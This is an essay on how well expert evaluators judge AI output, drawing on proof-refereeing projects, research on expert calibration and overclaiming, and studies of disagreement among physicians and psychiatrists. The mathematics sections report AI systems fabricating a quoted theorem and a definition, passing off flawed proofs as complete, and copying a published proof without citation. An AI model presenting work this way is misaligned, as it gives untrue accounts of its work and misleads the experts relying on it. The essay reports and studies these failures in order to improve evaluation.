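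Li (2017), in *Expertise versus Bias in Evaluation*, compared grant committees' decisions at the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) with the research that applicants went on to publish. She treated a committee member as close to an applicant if the member had cited the applicant's earlier work. Evaluators were better informed about the quality of projects in their own area, but also biased in those projects' favour, as a 2013 draft of the paper makes explicit. On balance, the extra information improved decisions slightly more than the bias harmed them, and Li warns that a funder who insists on impartial evaluators may end up with worse research.

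Closeness raised scores in one study and lowered them in the other. One possible reason is that the evaluators in the experiment did not know who had written the proposals, while NIH reviewers know the applicants' names and may want funding to go to their own area. In an American Economic Association summary of her study, Li compares a field whose reviewers favor their own area to an old boys' club that might put off a student from a minority group or a rural college.

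Evaluators whose specialty more closely matches the subject know more about it, but they may also grade more strictly or generously. This matters when a developer compares scores across subjects. If cardiologists grade a model's cardiology answers and general physicians grade its psychiatry answers, the model could score lower in cardiology only because its graders there specialise in the subject. Hiding which system wrote an answer removes one source of favouritism, but specialists may still grade more strictly or favour a particular approach. Specialist knowledge is also easier to apply to a narrow question, such as whether a dose is safe, than to an overall mark, which leaves more room for taste.

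### Refereeing AI-written proofs

Mathematics should be a good case for the argument that checking is easier than doing, because a proof is supposed to show its steps and mathematicians largely agree on what makes one valid. In 2026 AI systems wrote many research-level proofs, so mathematicians had to find out how hard they were to check.

The First Proof project tests AI systems on problems that mathematicians have solved in their own research but not yet made public. The original paper, *First Proof* (2026), set ten such problems in February and invited anyone to try them. The organisers arranged an online discussion but no formal grading. According to Moskowitz, in *First Proof's second batch of math problems test AI*, the organisers soon found some of the solutions nearly impossible to vet.

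OpenAI's chief scientist initially said that six of the company's ten solutions were likely to be correct, Scientific American reported. Within a week the company had dropped one of the six. OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) explains that staff had believed their solution to problem 2 was correct until they read the organisers' commentary and other mathematicians' analysis. Google's system appeared to solve six problems, though experts disagreed about one solution. In Scientific American's *As AI keeps improving, mathematicians struggle to foretell their own future*, the mathematician Daniel Litt describes models citing a published result as if it were stronger than it is, or burying a crucial mistake in a tedious calculation. Mohammed Abouzaid, one of the organisers, says that nobody who understood the vocabulary would make some of these mistakes. Correct use of technical language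 is a sign of competence in a human author, but a reader who relies on that sign will trust an AI-written proof too much.

For the next round, in June, the organisers recruited 30 referees, three for each problem, from lists the problems' authors had suggested. *First Proof Second Batch* (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) reports that two or three referees graded each solution without knowing which of four AI systems had written it. The referees met for two days at Harvard, and the editors turned their reports into one verdict per solution. Of 39 solutions, 17 passed as essentially flawless or needing only minor revisions, three needed major revisions and 19 failed. When a solution failed, its referees had nearly always agreed that it should.

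Catching the errors they found took very different amounts of specialised knowledge. The table describes five, with an estimate of the knowledge a reader would need to notice each.

| Field of the problem | Error in the AI solution | What would expose it |
|---|---|---|
| Metric geometry | Two inequalities whose sides grow at different rates when the shapes are enlarged | A routine check that most mathematicians could do |
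| Metric geometry | A "quoted" theorem, equivalent to the problem itself, that the cited paper does not contain | Opening the cited paper |
| Von Neumann algebras | An invented definition of the central concept | Knowing the real definition |
| Discrete probability | A key step that, slightly weakened, would still settle an open conjecture | Knowing the open problems in the area |
| Random processes (stochastic partial differential equations) | A result that allows negligible exceptions, cited as if it allowed none | Knowing exactly what the result says |

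Abouzaid and colleagues say the last of these errors would be hard for a non-expert to isolate. The AI presented its solution as complete, and most of what came before the error was correct. It even identified the point where the error occurred as the key to the proof. This fits a pattern in the referees' reports, in which AI systems often worked through routine steps in meticulous detail but treated the hardest one too briefly. A mathematician from another field might check the detailed parts, find them sound and accept the proof.

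Other results support the idea that judging can be easier than doing. The problem about random processes took its three human authors four to five weeks and required a mix of specialties, since some had the main idea of the proof and others knew how to establish the estimates it relied on. Yet all three referees judged one AI solution essentially flawless, even though it took a different route from the human one. On a problem in topology, all four systems found a counterexample, a single case that shows a general claim to be false, and all four solutions passed. The referees could also compare each AI solution with an existing human one, which most evaluators of new research cannot do.

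Checking an AI system's proofs can take far longer than producing them. OpenAI's ChatGPT 5.5 Pro attempted all ten problems in about six hours for $117. The referees' meeting took up to 60 working days of specialists' time, or about a day and a half for each of the 39 solutions. According to Moskowitz, some correct proofs took a mathematician hours to decipher. One solution in von Neumann algebras had the right approach, but only a limited number of experts could understand it as written, and a referee estimated that an expert would need between two days and a week to rewrite it.

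Close knowledge of the subject both helped and complicated the judging here too. Three systems solved a geometry problem by adapting a published proof by Richard Schwartz, who had also set the problem. One solution followed parts of his paper line by line, down to the labels on the diagrams, without citing it. Referees who knew the paper recognised the borrowing, which a reader checking only the logic would have missed. Another solution cited older papers but not Schwartz's, and one reviewer wrote that it was "pretty shocking that mine is not" cited. That reviewer was plainly well informed but also had a personal stake in the complaint. The organisers limited the effect of such complaints by telling referees never to rate a correct and comprehensible proof below "minor revisions" because of its citations or style.

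The October round scored correctness, exposition and attribution separately. Thirty reviewers again graded anonymous solutions, and wrong answers now received negative scores to encourage systems to submit nothing when unsure. First Proof (2026) announced that the best system, ProofCouncil, solved nine of the ten problems and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved seven. Only four of GPT-6 Astra's ten solutions had adequate citations. Anthropic's system *Siege* declined five problems and solved three of the other five, according to *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* (2026).

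Mathematicians from outside the area did not grade the same solutions in any of these rounds, so First Proof cannot measure how much less accurate a judge with a broader specialty would be. *RMA* (2026) had another group grade answers to the February problems, also with at least three experts in the area for each problem, who could decline any problem outside their expertise.

### Gemini's answers to Erdős problems

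A Google DeepMind project did use judges with broader specialties, because it had too many answers for its specialists to check. Paul Erdős left hundreds of unsolved problems, which the mathematician Thomas Bloom catalogues on a website. *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini* (Feng, Trinh and colleagues, 2026) describes running Aletheia, a research agent built on Google's Gemini model, on the 700 problems listed there as open in December 2025. Aletheia's own AI checker narrowed the answers to 212 that were potentially correct.

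A team of mathematicians then went through those answers. Most were not experts in the relevant area, and the project accepted that their quick judgements might be less accurate. They cut the list to 27 candidates, which specialists in each area examined carefully, asking outside experts when they were unsure whether a result was new. Twelve of the 212 answers were too ambiguous to grade. The final verdicts on the other 200 were:

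| Verdict | Answers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Fundamentally flawed | 137 | 68.5% |
| Technically correct, but did not answer the intended question | 50 | 25% |
| Correct and answered the intended question | 13 | 6.5% |

More than two-thirds of the answers that could be graded were wrong, even though the AI checker had passed them. The broader team seems to have caught most of these. If the 13 good answers were among the 27 candidates that reached the specialists, at most 14 flawed ones did too, so the broader team removed at least 123 of the 137 flawed answers. Mathematicians outside the area were evidently useful for rejecting bad proofs, but these totals don't show how many good ones they rejected by mistake.

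The remaining difficulties mostly concerned the standard an answer had to meet. In the 50 answers that were correct but missed the point, Aletheia had usually solved a flawed or misread version of the problem, often a trivial one. It had not seen the definitions on Bloom's site and sometimes chose a different, equally valid meaning for a technical term. In one case, Aletheia correctly solved a nontrivial problem that the site had copied accurately from a paper by Erdős. Outside experts then pointed out that Erdős had misstated the problem, which nobody would have discovered by checking the steps of the proof.

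Specialists also had to check whether the problems had already been solved. This search and working out the problems' intended meanings took longer than anything else in the project. The team had believed that Aletheia was the first to solve nine of the problems, but that number fell to five. One problem had been answered in an offhand remark in a 1981 paper, whose authors seem not to have realised they were solving an Erdős problem. In a later test, *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) required a computer-checked proof for every solution, which establishes whether an argument is valid but not whether it is new. Feng and colleagues conclude that non-mathematicians or software may be able to confirm that a solution is correct, but only expert mathematicians can accurately judge its significance.

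By October 2026 there were far more proofs than a small group of specialists could read. OpenAI released results on 372 open problems from most areas of mathematics on a single day. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that four days later three proofs had been withdrawn and 14 repaired, and notes that repairs are normal in research mathematics. Only 78 of the results were counterexamples, which are often quick to check. Most of the others were general proofs, where any step can contain an error.

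## Whether experts know where their competence ends

When there are hundreds of AI-written proofs to check and only a few specialists to read them, someone has to decide which evaluator receives which item. Many projects leave part of this decision to the evaluators, as the German project did when it let physicians abstain. This is much cheaper than paying someone else to sort every item, but it works only if evaluators can recognise the items they are likely to get wrong.

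### What self-knowledge is worth

In an invented example, a project sends its evaluators 100 items, 30 of which fall outside their specialty. The evaluators correctly judge 90% of items inside their specialty and 60% of those outside it. They can refer an item to the right specialist, who judges 90% of referred items correctly.

| Outside items referred | Correct, inside specialty (70 items) | Correct, outside but kept | Correct, outside and referred | Overall accuracy |
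|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63 | 18 | 0 | 81% |
| Half | 63 | 9 | 13.5 | 85.5% |
| All | 63 | 0 | 27 | 90% |

Evaluators who always know where their specialty ends cut the error rate from 19% to 10%.

The middle row assumes that evaluators refer a random half of the outside items. In practice, they would refer the ones they feel unsure about, so the result depends on whether those are the ones they would get wrong. On their own, they would get 18 of the 30 outside items right and 12 wrong. If the 15 they refer include all 12 they would get wrong, overall accuracy rises to 91.5%. If they are confident about exactly those 12 and refer 15 they would have got right, accuracy falls to 79.5%, which is worse than referring nothing. Both cases are extreme, but they show that a project can't tell from the number of referrals alone whether referring is helping.

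### When confidence deserves trust

Daniel Kahneman had long studied errors in intuitive judgement, while Gary Klein had long studied people with impressive intuition, such as fire commanders. They expected to disagree about experts, but in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (Kahneman and Klein, 2009) they agreed on two conditions necessary for trustworthy intuition. The environment must be regular enough that what the expert can observe is a good sign of what will happen, and the expert must have a chance to learn those signs through long practice with quick, clear feedback.

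Nurses in neonatal intensive care meet both conditions. Some could detect life-threatening infections in infants before blood tests came back positive, although at first they couldn't say how. Share traders fail the first condition, because a share's price already reflects any public information that would help predict it. People can also learn the wrong lesson from feedback. Kahneman and Klein recount the story of an early 20th-century physician who often had hunches about which patients were about to develop typhoid. He checked by feeling their tongues, but he didn't wash his hands, so he infected the patients himself and his hunches came true.

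In *Expertise in Decision Making*, Larrick and Feiler describe a consensus since the 1990s that expertise in decision making exists but emerges only under conditions researchers can specify.

The same person can meet the conditions in one task and not in another. Kahneman and Klein call this fractionated expertise and believe it is the norm. They draw on a 1992 review by the psychologist James Shanteau, who listed the occupations in which experienced people performed well and those in which they performed badly. Physicians, nurses and auditors appeared on both lists. Auditors may be good at judging accounts receivable and much worse at spotting signs of fraud. Weather forecasters predict temperature better than hail, and a financial analyst who can judge whether a company's products will sell may have no skill at judging whether its shares are cheap. A project that routes items by job title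 would miss these divisions.

Experts' confidence doesn't reliably show where their competence ends either. According to Kahneman and Klein, confidence often depends on how well the available information fits together rather than on its quality, so people tend to be overconfident when the evidence is flimsy and repetitive. A fluent AI answer could make an evaluator overconfident in the same way.

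Klein was more hopeful than Kahneman about experts' awareness of their limits. He pointed to physicians who notice that a case fits no familiar category and start a deliberate search for the diagnosis. The two reconciled their views by agreeing that experience teaches people to notice when a case is odd, but not to tell a skilled hunch from an unskilled one, because both feel the same. An evaluator is therefore more likely to refer an item that looks strange than an unusual item that looks ordinary.

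Weather forecasters, engineers and logistics specialists seem to know their limits. They typically resist requests to judge matters outside their competence, which Kahneman and Klein associate with standard methods, clear feedback and direct consequences for error. AI evaluation often lacks the last two. A cardiologist may see the result of giving a patient the wrong drug within days, but may never learn that an AI answer they approved recommended the wrong one.

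### Forecasts inside and outside a specialty

In some tasks it makes no difference where an expert's specialty ends, because nobody has any skill. For *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), the psychologist Philip Tetlock asked 284 experts how likely they thought various long-term political and economic outcomes were, such as whether a trend would continue, speed up or reverse, and compared their forecasts with what happened. As Kahneman and Klein recount, the experts were no better than untrained newspaper readers. The experts were also about as accurate on regions outside their specialty as on their own.

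Kahneman and Klein blame the task rather than the experts, because they think large historical developments are too complex to predict far in advance. They ask what the 20th century would have been like if the fertilised eggs that became Hitler, Stalin and Mao had been female.

Chess players perform about 200 rating points worse outside their familiar openings, but Tetlock's experts forecast about as well outside their specialty as within it, because specializing gave them no advantage. Having an Iran specialist judge an AI system's twenty-year forecast for Iran would probably not make the verdict more valid. The specialist would still be the right person to check what the answer says about Iran's constitution or its last election, but often being right about such facts may make the specialist feel qualified to judge the forecast too.

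### Epistemic trespassing

In *Epistemic Trespassing*, Ballantyne (2018) describes an epistemic trespasser as an expert in one field who passes judgement in another without the competence to do so. One of his examples is Linus Pauling, who won Nobel Prizes for chemistry and peace and later claimed that huge doses of vitamin C could treat cancer. Medical researchers tested such treatments and did not find the effects he promised, and Pauling accused the medical establishment of fraud.

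According to Ballantyne, expertise in a field requires having enough of its evidence and enough skill to interpret it. Outsiders can lack either or both. A cardiologist who reads an AI system's advice on antidepressants may know how to judge a clinical trial but not know which antidepressant trials exist.

Trespassing is harder to notice when a question belongs to several fields. Ballantyne calls such questions "hybridized" and gives the example of what caused the extinction at the end of the Cretaceous. Palaeontologists, geologists, climatologists and oceanographers all have relevant evidence, and any of them might think the question belongs to their own field.

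He argues that experts who realise they are trespassing have a reason to become less confident, unless they can offer a good defence. He considers three:

- The other field has nothing relevant to add. An expert usually has to know the other field well, or consult someone who does, before dismissing it.
- The expert's own evidence settles the question. This is hard to believe while specialists are still arguing about it.
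- The expert's skills carry over. Small changes in a task can stop a skill from transferring, so the expert needs a track record in the new field, and even then may lack its evidence.

Ballantyne concludes that trespassers can rarely rely on any of these, and that they should usually either acquire the missing expertise or give confident answers only to the parts of a question that fall within their own field. He also allows conditional answers. A cardiologist could approve the heart drugs in a treatment plan provided that a nephrologist confirms the doses. Evaluation projects could accept conditional verdicts, since a choice between "correct", "incorrect" and "abstain" gives the cardiologist no way to record this partial judgment.

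The main objection is that crossing fields is often necessary and sometimes very fruitful. In 1944 the physicist Erwin Schrödinger published a book on biology, which he began by acknowledging that scientists are not supposed to write about subjects they have not mastered. James Watson and Francis Crick, who worked out the structure of DNA nine years later, both credited the book as an influence. Noahpinion's *Epistemic trespassing, or epistemic squatting?* raises the further problem of who defines the boundaries of expertise. If a field's members define them, they can dismiss outside critics without answering the criticism.

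Levy and Varley, in *Mind the guardrails*, take a position in between. They think trespassers have the relevant skills and evidence more often than most philosophers have recognised, but also need a good sense of how and to whom they should defer. Ballantyne himself suspects that people must trespass to answer most important questions, and suggests that they never do it alone. If a colleague from the other field tests an answer and finds it sound, the trespasser has more reason to believe it. He also doesn't object to experts investigating another field, as long as they don't hold confident opinions about it. Much of the dispute is therefore about how confident an outsider is entitled to be.

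How far to trust an outsider's judgment of AI output also depends on whether the outsider approves or rejects it. Mathematicians from outside the area screened Gemini's answers to the Erdős problems and caught most of the flawed ones. An outsider can reject an answer after finding one clear mistake, but approving it requires assuming that a specialist would find no mistakes the outsider missed. A project could therefore act on an outsider's well-explained objection but ask a specialist to confirm an approval.

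Ballantyne predicts that many trespassers will ignore his advice because they won't realise it applies to them. He cites the Dunning–Kruger effect, the finding that people who know little about a subject tend to overestimate how much they know. *Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences* points out that part of this effect is a statistical artefact, though researchers disagree about how large a part. People with the lowest scores on a test have usually had some bad luck, so their estimates of their own ability look too high even if they are no worse than other people at judging it.

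### Claiming to know things that don't exist

One way around that problem is to ask people about things nobody can know. Stav Atir, Emily Rosenzweig and David Dunning did this in *When Knowledge Knows No Bounds* (2015), which reports five studies with 570 participants. In one study, 100 people rated their general knowledge of personal finance and then their knowledge of 15 financial terms. The researchers had made up three of the terms: pre-rated stocks, fixed-rate deduction and annualized credit (Association for Psychological Science, *Self-Proclaimed Experts More Vulnerable to the Illusion of Knowledge*). People who thought they knew more about finance were more likely to claim knowledge of the invented terms, however much they actually knew. The researchers call such claims overclaiming.

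Participants might have wanted to look clever, so in another study the researchers warned some people that the list would contain fakes. According to Scientific American's *You Don't Know as Much as You Think*, the warning made people more cautious overall, but those who rated their own knowledge highly still overclaimed more than the others. Similarly, if a project tells its evaluators to abstain when unsure, everyone might abstain more often, with people who already doubted themselves abstaining the most.

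The last study tested whether feeling like an expert causes overclaiming. The researchers gave some people an easy quiz on American geography, some a hard quiz, and the rest no quiz. Those who took the easy quiz came to think they knew more about geography, and were then more likely to claim familiarity with places that do not exist, such as Cashmere, Oregon. *Experts are especially prone to claiming they know more than they do* (Fradera, 2015) explains the researchers' theory that people who have no memory of a term go by a vague feeling of familiarity, and trust this feeling more when they believe they know the subject.

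Fradera's title overstates the evidence. The studies showed that feeling knowledgeable makes people more likely to overclaim, but many of the people who felt that way were probably not specialists. The same three researchers later pooled 17 studies to examine real knowledge and found that people who knew more about a topic were somewhat less likely to overclaim (OBHDP, 2024). A project that assigns items according to evaluators' ratings of their own knowledge selects for both real expertise and the feeling of expertise.

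Yuhan Han and Dunning found a similar mixture when they quizzed experts and non-experts in climate science, psychological statistics and investment, and asked how confident they were in each answer. Experts were less overconfident on average, according to the John Templeton Foundation. But when they chose a wrong answer, they were at least as confident in it as non-experts were. A project that relies on low confidence to find mistakes would miss many of the experts' mistakes.

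### Explaining what one used to know

Experts can also overestimate themselves inside their own field. The standard way to test this is to ask people how well they understand something, have them explain it, and then ask again. *Understanding, fast and shallow* describes the original experiment, in which participants rated their understanding of 48 items, such as zippers and can openers, on a seven-point scale. After they wrote step-by-step explanations of four of the items, answered a question about how each worked and read an expert's explanation, their ratings fell. The drop was larger for mechanisms than for facts, such as the names of capital cities, or procedures, such as cooking pasta.

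In *The Curse of Expertise* (2016), Matthew Fisher and Frank Keil found that people with more education accurately judged how well they could explain topics outside the subject they had studied. They overestimated how well they could explain topics related to that subject, and were surprised by how little they could explain. Fisher and Keil's explanation is that people remember having learned the material but don't notice how much detail they have forgotten.

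This suggests that evaluators may be overconfident within their specialty as well as outside it. A cardiologist who studied kidney function in medical school may accept a question about it because it was once familiar, and the same could happen with a part of cardiology they haven't practised for years. A project could use the explanation test by asking evaluators to write down why a dose is safe before they say how sure they are. This takes time, but it shows what they have forgotten before the project relies on their judgment.

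### Seeing one's own specialty in a case

Routing by self-assessment can also fail when an evaluator misreads what an item is about. Hashem, Chi and Friedman tested for this in *Medical errors as a result of specialization* (2003). They gave four patient cases to each of 32 board-certified physicians from four subspecialties of internal medicine. They then analysed what the physicians said as they worked and the probabilities each physician assigned to possible diagnoses.

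The physicians thought of more diagnoses within their own specialty than outside it, and considered them more likely. Hashem and colleagues conclude that specialists try to "pull" cases towards their specialty. This may be reasonable in a clinic, because most patients sent to a cardiologist have some reason to be there, but it is a poor habit for an evaluator who receives questions from all of medicine, where heart disease is much less common.

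Pulling a case toward one's own specialty is especially harmful to routing because the evaluator sees no reason to refer it. A cardiologist who reads about a breathless patient and thinks of heart failure will feel well qualified to judge an AI system's diagnosis, even if the patient has a lung disease. An abstain button doesn't help, because the cardiologist isn't in doubt.

The same habit may make narrow specialists worse than generalists at some jobs. A commentary summarised on AHRQ PSNet, a US government patient-safety website, suggests that specialists facing complex diagnoses are more prone to anchoring, or holding on to a first impression. It recommends that they practise their generalist skills and consult other disciplines. This is opinion rather than measurement, but together with the experiment it is a reason to let someone other than the specialist decide which specialty an item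 belongs to.

### Testing evaluators on known answers

Since experts' confidence can mislead, a project can measure how far to trust it. The mathematician Roger Cooke described a method for this in *Experts in Uncertainty* (1991), and risk analysts have used it for subjects such as volcanic eruptions and nuclear accidents. Experts answer the real questions along with seed questions, whose answers the analyst knows and the experts don't. For each question, an expert gives a middle estimate, a low value that the truth has only a 5% chance of falling below, and a high value that it has only a 5% chance of exceeding.

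If the expert is well calibrated, about 90% of the true answers will lie between their low and high values. Cooke's calibration score is the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would do at least as badly by chance, so a score near zero is strong evidence of poor calibration. A second score rewards narrow ranges, because otherwise an expert could do well with ranges too wide to be useful. The analyst can give more weight to experts who score well on both.

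Most AI evaluators give verdicts instead of numerical estimates, but a project can test them in a similar way. Suppose an evaluator claims to be 90% sure of each of 20 verdicts. Someone who was truly right 90% of the time would get 14 or fewer right only about 1% of the time, so a score of 14 strongly suggests overconfidence. A score of 7 out of 10 is the same proportion but much weaker evidence, since the same person would get 7 or fewer right about 7% of the time. Telling evaluators their scores would also give them some of the feedback that Kahneman and Klein consider necessary for skill.

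The usual objection to seed questions is that they may not resemble the real task. Their answers are already settled, whereas projects often need specialists to give answers that nobody has checked. Skill can also vary between two cases with the same diagnosis, so good calibration on one set of cases may not carry over to another. Analysts can hold back some seed questions and check whether scores on the rest predict performance on them, but this doesn't test whether the scores predict performance on the real task. The method works best when the correct answers to real items become known later anyway, as when a court rules or a patient's test result comes back, because those items can then be used as seed questions.

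An easy entrance test could make evaluators feel more expert than they are, as the easy geography quiz did to participants in the overclaiming experiments. In seven later studies by Atir and her colleagues, which OBHDP (2025) summarises, people were more likely to claim knowledge of invented financial terms when the list also contained familiar terms, such as "bond" and "debt", than when it contained obscure ones. After many routine cardiology questions, an evaluator may therefore be more likely to accept an unfamiliar one.

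A test of routing also has to include items that the evaluator should refer. In the invented example, 20 questions from inside the specialty would show that the evaluators are about 90% accurate there, but not how they handle the 30 outside items that cause most of the mistakes. The project could add 20 questions from outside the specialty and count how many the evaluators refer. If they referred eight, overall accuracy in the example would be about 84.6%, assuming that they refer real outside items at the same rate and are no better than chance at picking the ones they would get wrong. A few of the questions could be about drugs that don't exist.

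## What disagreement between experts shows

Many projects lack questions with known answers, so they give the same output to two or more experts and compare the verdicts. When the verdicts differ, the project has to find out why before it can do anything about it. One evaluator may not know enough about the subject, and a closer match between evaluator and item would help with that. But experts who know a subject well also disagree about it, for three main reasons:

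- Carelessness or chance. At the end of a long day, a cardiologist checking the treatment plan misreads a dose that they would normally question.
- Missing information. The plan doesn't give the patient's latest kidney results. One nephrologist assumes the kidneys are stable and passes the doses, while another assumes they are getting worse and fails them.
- Different professional standards. Two psychiatrists know that the antidepressant raises the risk of bleeding. One thinks the relief from depression is worth that risk, and the other does not.

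Using narrower specialists would not obviously remove any of these causes of disagreement. Specialists in heart failure also get tired. A kidney specialist is more likely than a generalist to notice that the kidney results are missing, but cannot supply them. Narrowing can resolve some differences in standards. If a cardiologist and a psychiatrist disagree because their specialties have different customs, a project can end the disagreement by using only psychiatrists, but this doesn't work when psychiatrists disagree among themselves.

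### Kinds of noise

Daniel Kahneman, Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein call unwanted variation in judgements "noise" and divide it into categories. *Noise is an underrecognized problem in medical decision making* (Dlugos, Mazwi and colleagues, 2025) applies these categories to 14 studies of physicians. Level noise is variation in how strict people are on average. Pattern noise is variation in how they react to particular cases, and it has two parts. Stable pattern noise returns whenever a person sees the same case, while occasion noise comes from passing influences such as fatigue or hunger.

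The constant one-mark gap between the two evaluators in the ICC example was level noise. If one evaluator scores three outputs 4, 6 and 8 and a colleague scores them 8, 6 and 4, their averages are the same but they rank the outputs in opposite order, which is pattern noise. If that colleague gives the same scores a month later, the pattern is stable.

As an example of stable pattern noise, Dlugos and colleagues describe a doctor who always sends farmers with chest pain for an angiogram, an X-ray of the heart's arteries, because he once missed an important diagnosis in a farmer. If the clinic is running late and he therefore tells another patient that the pain is only a muscle strain, that is occasion noise.

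Carelessness produces occasion noise. Different standards produce level noise if one standard is stricter throughout, and stable pattern noise if the two conflict only on certain cases. Missing information can produce stable pattern noise if an evaluator fills the gap the same way each time, or occasion noise if the evaluator doesn't. The people running a project therefore can't identify the cause of a disagreement from the scores alone, and usually have to ask the evaluators for their reasons.

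Measuring occasion noise requires showing the same person the same case twice. Dlugos and colleagues describe a survey in which surgeons gave opinions on 19 test cases at different times, and at least 20% of the answers changed on 12 of them. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) cites a study in which pathologists who looked again at breast biopsies with atypia (abnormal cells that are not cancer) repeated their own earlier diagnosis only 53% of the time. Reading biopsies is already a narrow task, and two pathologists are unlikely to agree with each other more often than each agrees with their own earlier reading.

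### Why physicians disagreed in HealthBench

Borgohain and Mariathas measured how much each possible source contributes to disagreement in HealthBench, OpenAI's test of health conversations. They analysed 60,896 judgements by 186 physicians on whether an AI response met a written criterion. The 34 criteria covered matters such as asking for more context and referring people to emergency care. The judgements covered 29,511 cases, each pairing one response with one criterion. Exactly two physicians judged 94.1% of the cases, and the physicians disagreed on 22.5%.

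The physician's identity explained 2.4% of the variation in the verdicts ("met" or "not met"). This is level noise, and it was so small that removing the votes of seven physicians with unusual grading habits lowered the disagreement rate by only 0.06 percentage points. The criterion being applied explained 15.8%, because responses meet some criteria much more often than others. Neither factor explained the remaining 81.8%.

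Borgohain and Mariathas treat that 81.8% as pattern and occasion noise, which overstates the noise. Their model has no term for the individual response, so the 81.8% also includes differences between responses that both physicians saw, as when one response clearly meets a criterion and another clearly fails it. A rough calculation separates the two. Two physicians gave different verdicts on the same case about 22% of the time. For yes-or-no verdicts, disagreement contributes half that rate to the variance, or 0.11, which is about 61% of the total variance of 0.18. Subtracting the 2.4% for physicians' strictness leaves about 58% for pattern and occasion noise. The rest of the 81.8%, about 23% of the total variance, reflects real differences between responses. Pattern and occasion noise is still more than twenty times as large as the effect of physicians' strictness.

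Borgohain and Mariathas then looked for features that disputed cases have in common. The criterion explained only 3.6% to 6.9% of the variation in disagreement, depending on the measure. The medical subject didn't explain much either. Physicians split on 20.8% of cases in family medicine, 24.1% in emergency medicine and 25.0% in ophthalmology, and none of the 300 comparisons between pairs of specialties was statistically significant. Predictions based on features of the text, such as length and wording, ranked a disputed case above an undisputed one 58% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. These predictions were too weak for a project to use them to send contentious cases to extra evaluators.

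Missing information had a clearer effect. In a separate exercise, physicians had labelled some of the conversations according to whether they involved uncertainty and of what kind. These labels covered 8,526 cases:

| Uncertainty in the conversation | Cases | Physicians disagreed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2,730 | 13.2% |
| Only real medical uncertainty | 2,376 | 13.4% |
| Missing context or ambiguous wording | 3,420 | 28.0% |

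Missing context or ambiguous wording multiplied the odds of disagreement by 2.55. Real medical uncertainty had no detectable effect, perhaps because physicians can agree that a response should acknowledge the uncertainty.

These labels explain only 3.4% of the variation in disagreement, so Borgohain and Mariathas conclude that most disputes would remain even if developers wrote better scenarios. They are right, but the figure understates the possible benefit. If adding the missing context brought the third group's rate down to 13.2%, disputes among the labelled cases would fall by about 31%. This assumes that the missing context, and not some other difference between the conversations, caused the extra disagreement.

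Borgohain and Mariathas also tested whether physicians disagreed less when they judged cases in their own specialty, and found no effect, but the test was weak. The dataset does not record physicians' specialties, so they inferred each one from the cases the physician had graded. On average, only about 42% of those cases belonged to the inferred specialty. An AI model had also classified the conversations by specialty. Family medicine and internal medicine accounted for 41% of the conversations, and many physicians can probably judge those reasonably well. Even a better test of disagreement would not show whether specialists are right more often.

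Nobody in the dataset judged the same case twice, so the analysis can't separate stable differences between experts from passing ones. Based on the study of pathologists, Borgohain and Mariathas suggest that occasion noise, the variation in one person's judgments of the same case at different times, could account for 20% to 40% of the unexplained remainder. This estimate is little more than a guess, because biopsies are so different from chatbot responses.

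*OpenMTB-Audit* (Ashrafi, Luo and colleagues, 2026), a smaller study, matched its evaluators to the items much more closely. Two oncologists who routinely treat the most common type of lung cancer judged 50 invented cases of that disease. They decided whether the evidence supported a proposed treatment, partly supported it or did not support it, or whether the case gave too little information to tell. They agreed on 34 of the 50, for a kappa of 0.553. The cases were harder than usual, since 30 came from those on which AI systems had disagreed. Seven of the 16 disagreements between the oncologists were about whether a case gave enough information.

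### Three psychiatrists

Psychiatry is a good test of whether experts in the same specialty share the same standards. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback*, Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026) had three certified psychiatrists rate 360 responses by four AI models to invented messages about mental health. The psychiatrists scored each response from 1 to 5 on eight factors, without knowing which model had written it. Beforehand, they spent 90 minutes together going through the scales and practising on other responses.

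| Factor | ICC for a single psychiatrist |
|---|---|
| Active listening | 0.295 |
| Actionability and encouragement | 0.274 |
| Relevance | 0.256 |
| Correctness | 0.204 |
| Empathy and validation | 0.204 |
| Severity of potential harm | 0.186 |
| Likelihood of potential harm | 0.161 |
| Boundaries and ethical disclaimers | 0.087 |

All eight ICCs are poor. With all the factors pooled, only about 27% of the variation in scores came from differences between the responses. This may be partly because the psychiatrists' average scores were fairly high, from 3.64 to 4.19, which left little variation to detect. Scores were typically about half a point from the group's average, so the disagreement looks less serious than the ICCs suggest.

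Experts disagreed more on the more dangerous topics. Scores deviated by an average of 0.598 points for responses that risked supporting suicidal thoughts and 0.566 for those that risked supporting self-harm, compared with 0.461 for responses about attention-deficit/hyperactivity disorder (ADHD). Jafari and colleagues describe suicide and self-harm as the most disputed topics, although the deviation was slightly higher for responses that risked reinforcing hallucinations, at 0.602. The difference between suicide and ADHD was statistically significant but only about 0.14 points.

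The researchers then interviewed the psychiatrists about how they had judged the responses. Expert A first asked whether a response could hurt someone, and usually passed a harmless one even if it did little good. Expert B cared most about whether the user would seek help, so a safe response could still fail if it was so cold that the person closed the chat. Expert C looked for attention to the user's culture and circumstances, and was the strictest of the three overall.

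These differences affected the scores for boundaries, which measured how clearly a response set out the limits of an AI system. Expert A averaged 3.82 and Expert C averaged 2.13. Expert C gave a 2 to 332 of the 360 responses, and explained that a high score required the response to say explicitly that it came from an AI and not a professional. Expert A was satisfied if a response didn't claim to be therapy and suggested professional help. Both understood the question and applied their own rule consistently. In Kahneman's terms, this is mostly level noise. Expert C's scoring also helps explain the very low ICC, because a psychiatrist who gives nearly every response the same score barely distinguishes between them.

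Jafari and colleagues conclude that the disagreement came from coherent clinical philosophies, not measurement error. The interviews support this for boundaries, but the general conclusion is less certain. Only one psychiatrist represented each philosophy, so the study can't separate a school of thought from one person's habits. The psychiatrists also explained their approaches after scoring, and may have made their decisions sound more principled than they were. Each scored every response only once, so the study can't show how much a psychiatrist's own scores would vary from one occasion to another.

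Missing information probably also caused some of the disagreement. Expert B said that raters have to imagine who is receiving the response, and may imagine different people. Expert A pointed out that raters couldn't see the user's age or what support the user had from other people. Adding these details might have brought the scores closer together, but an AI system often has to reply without them too.

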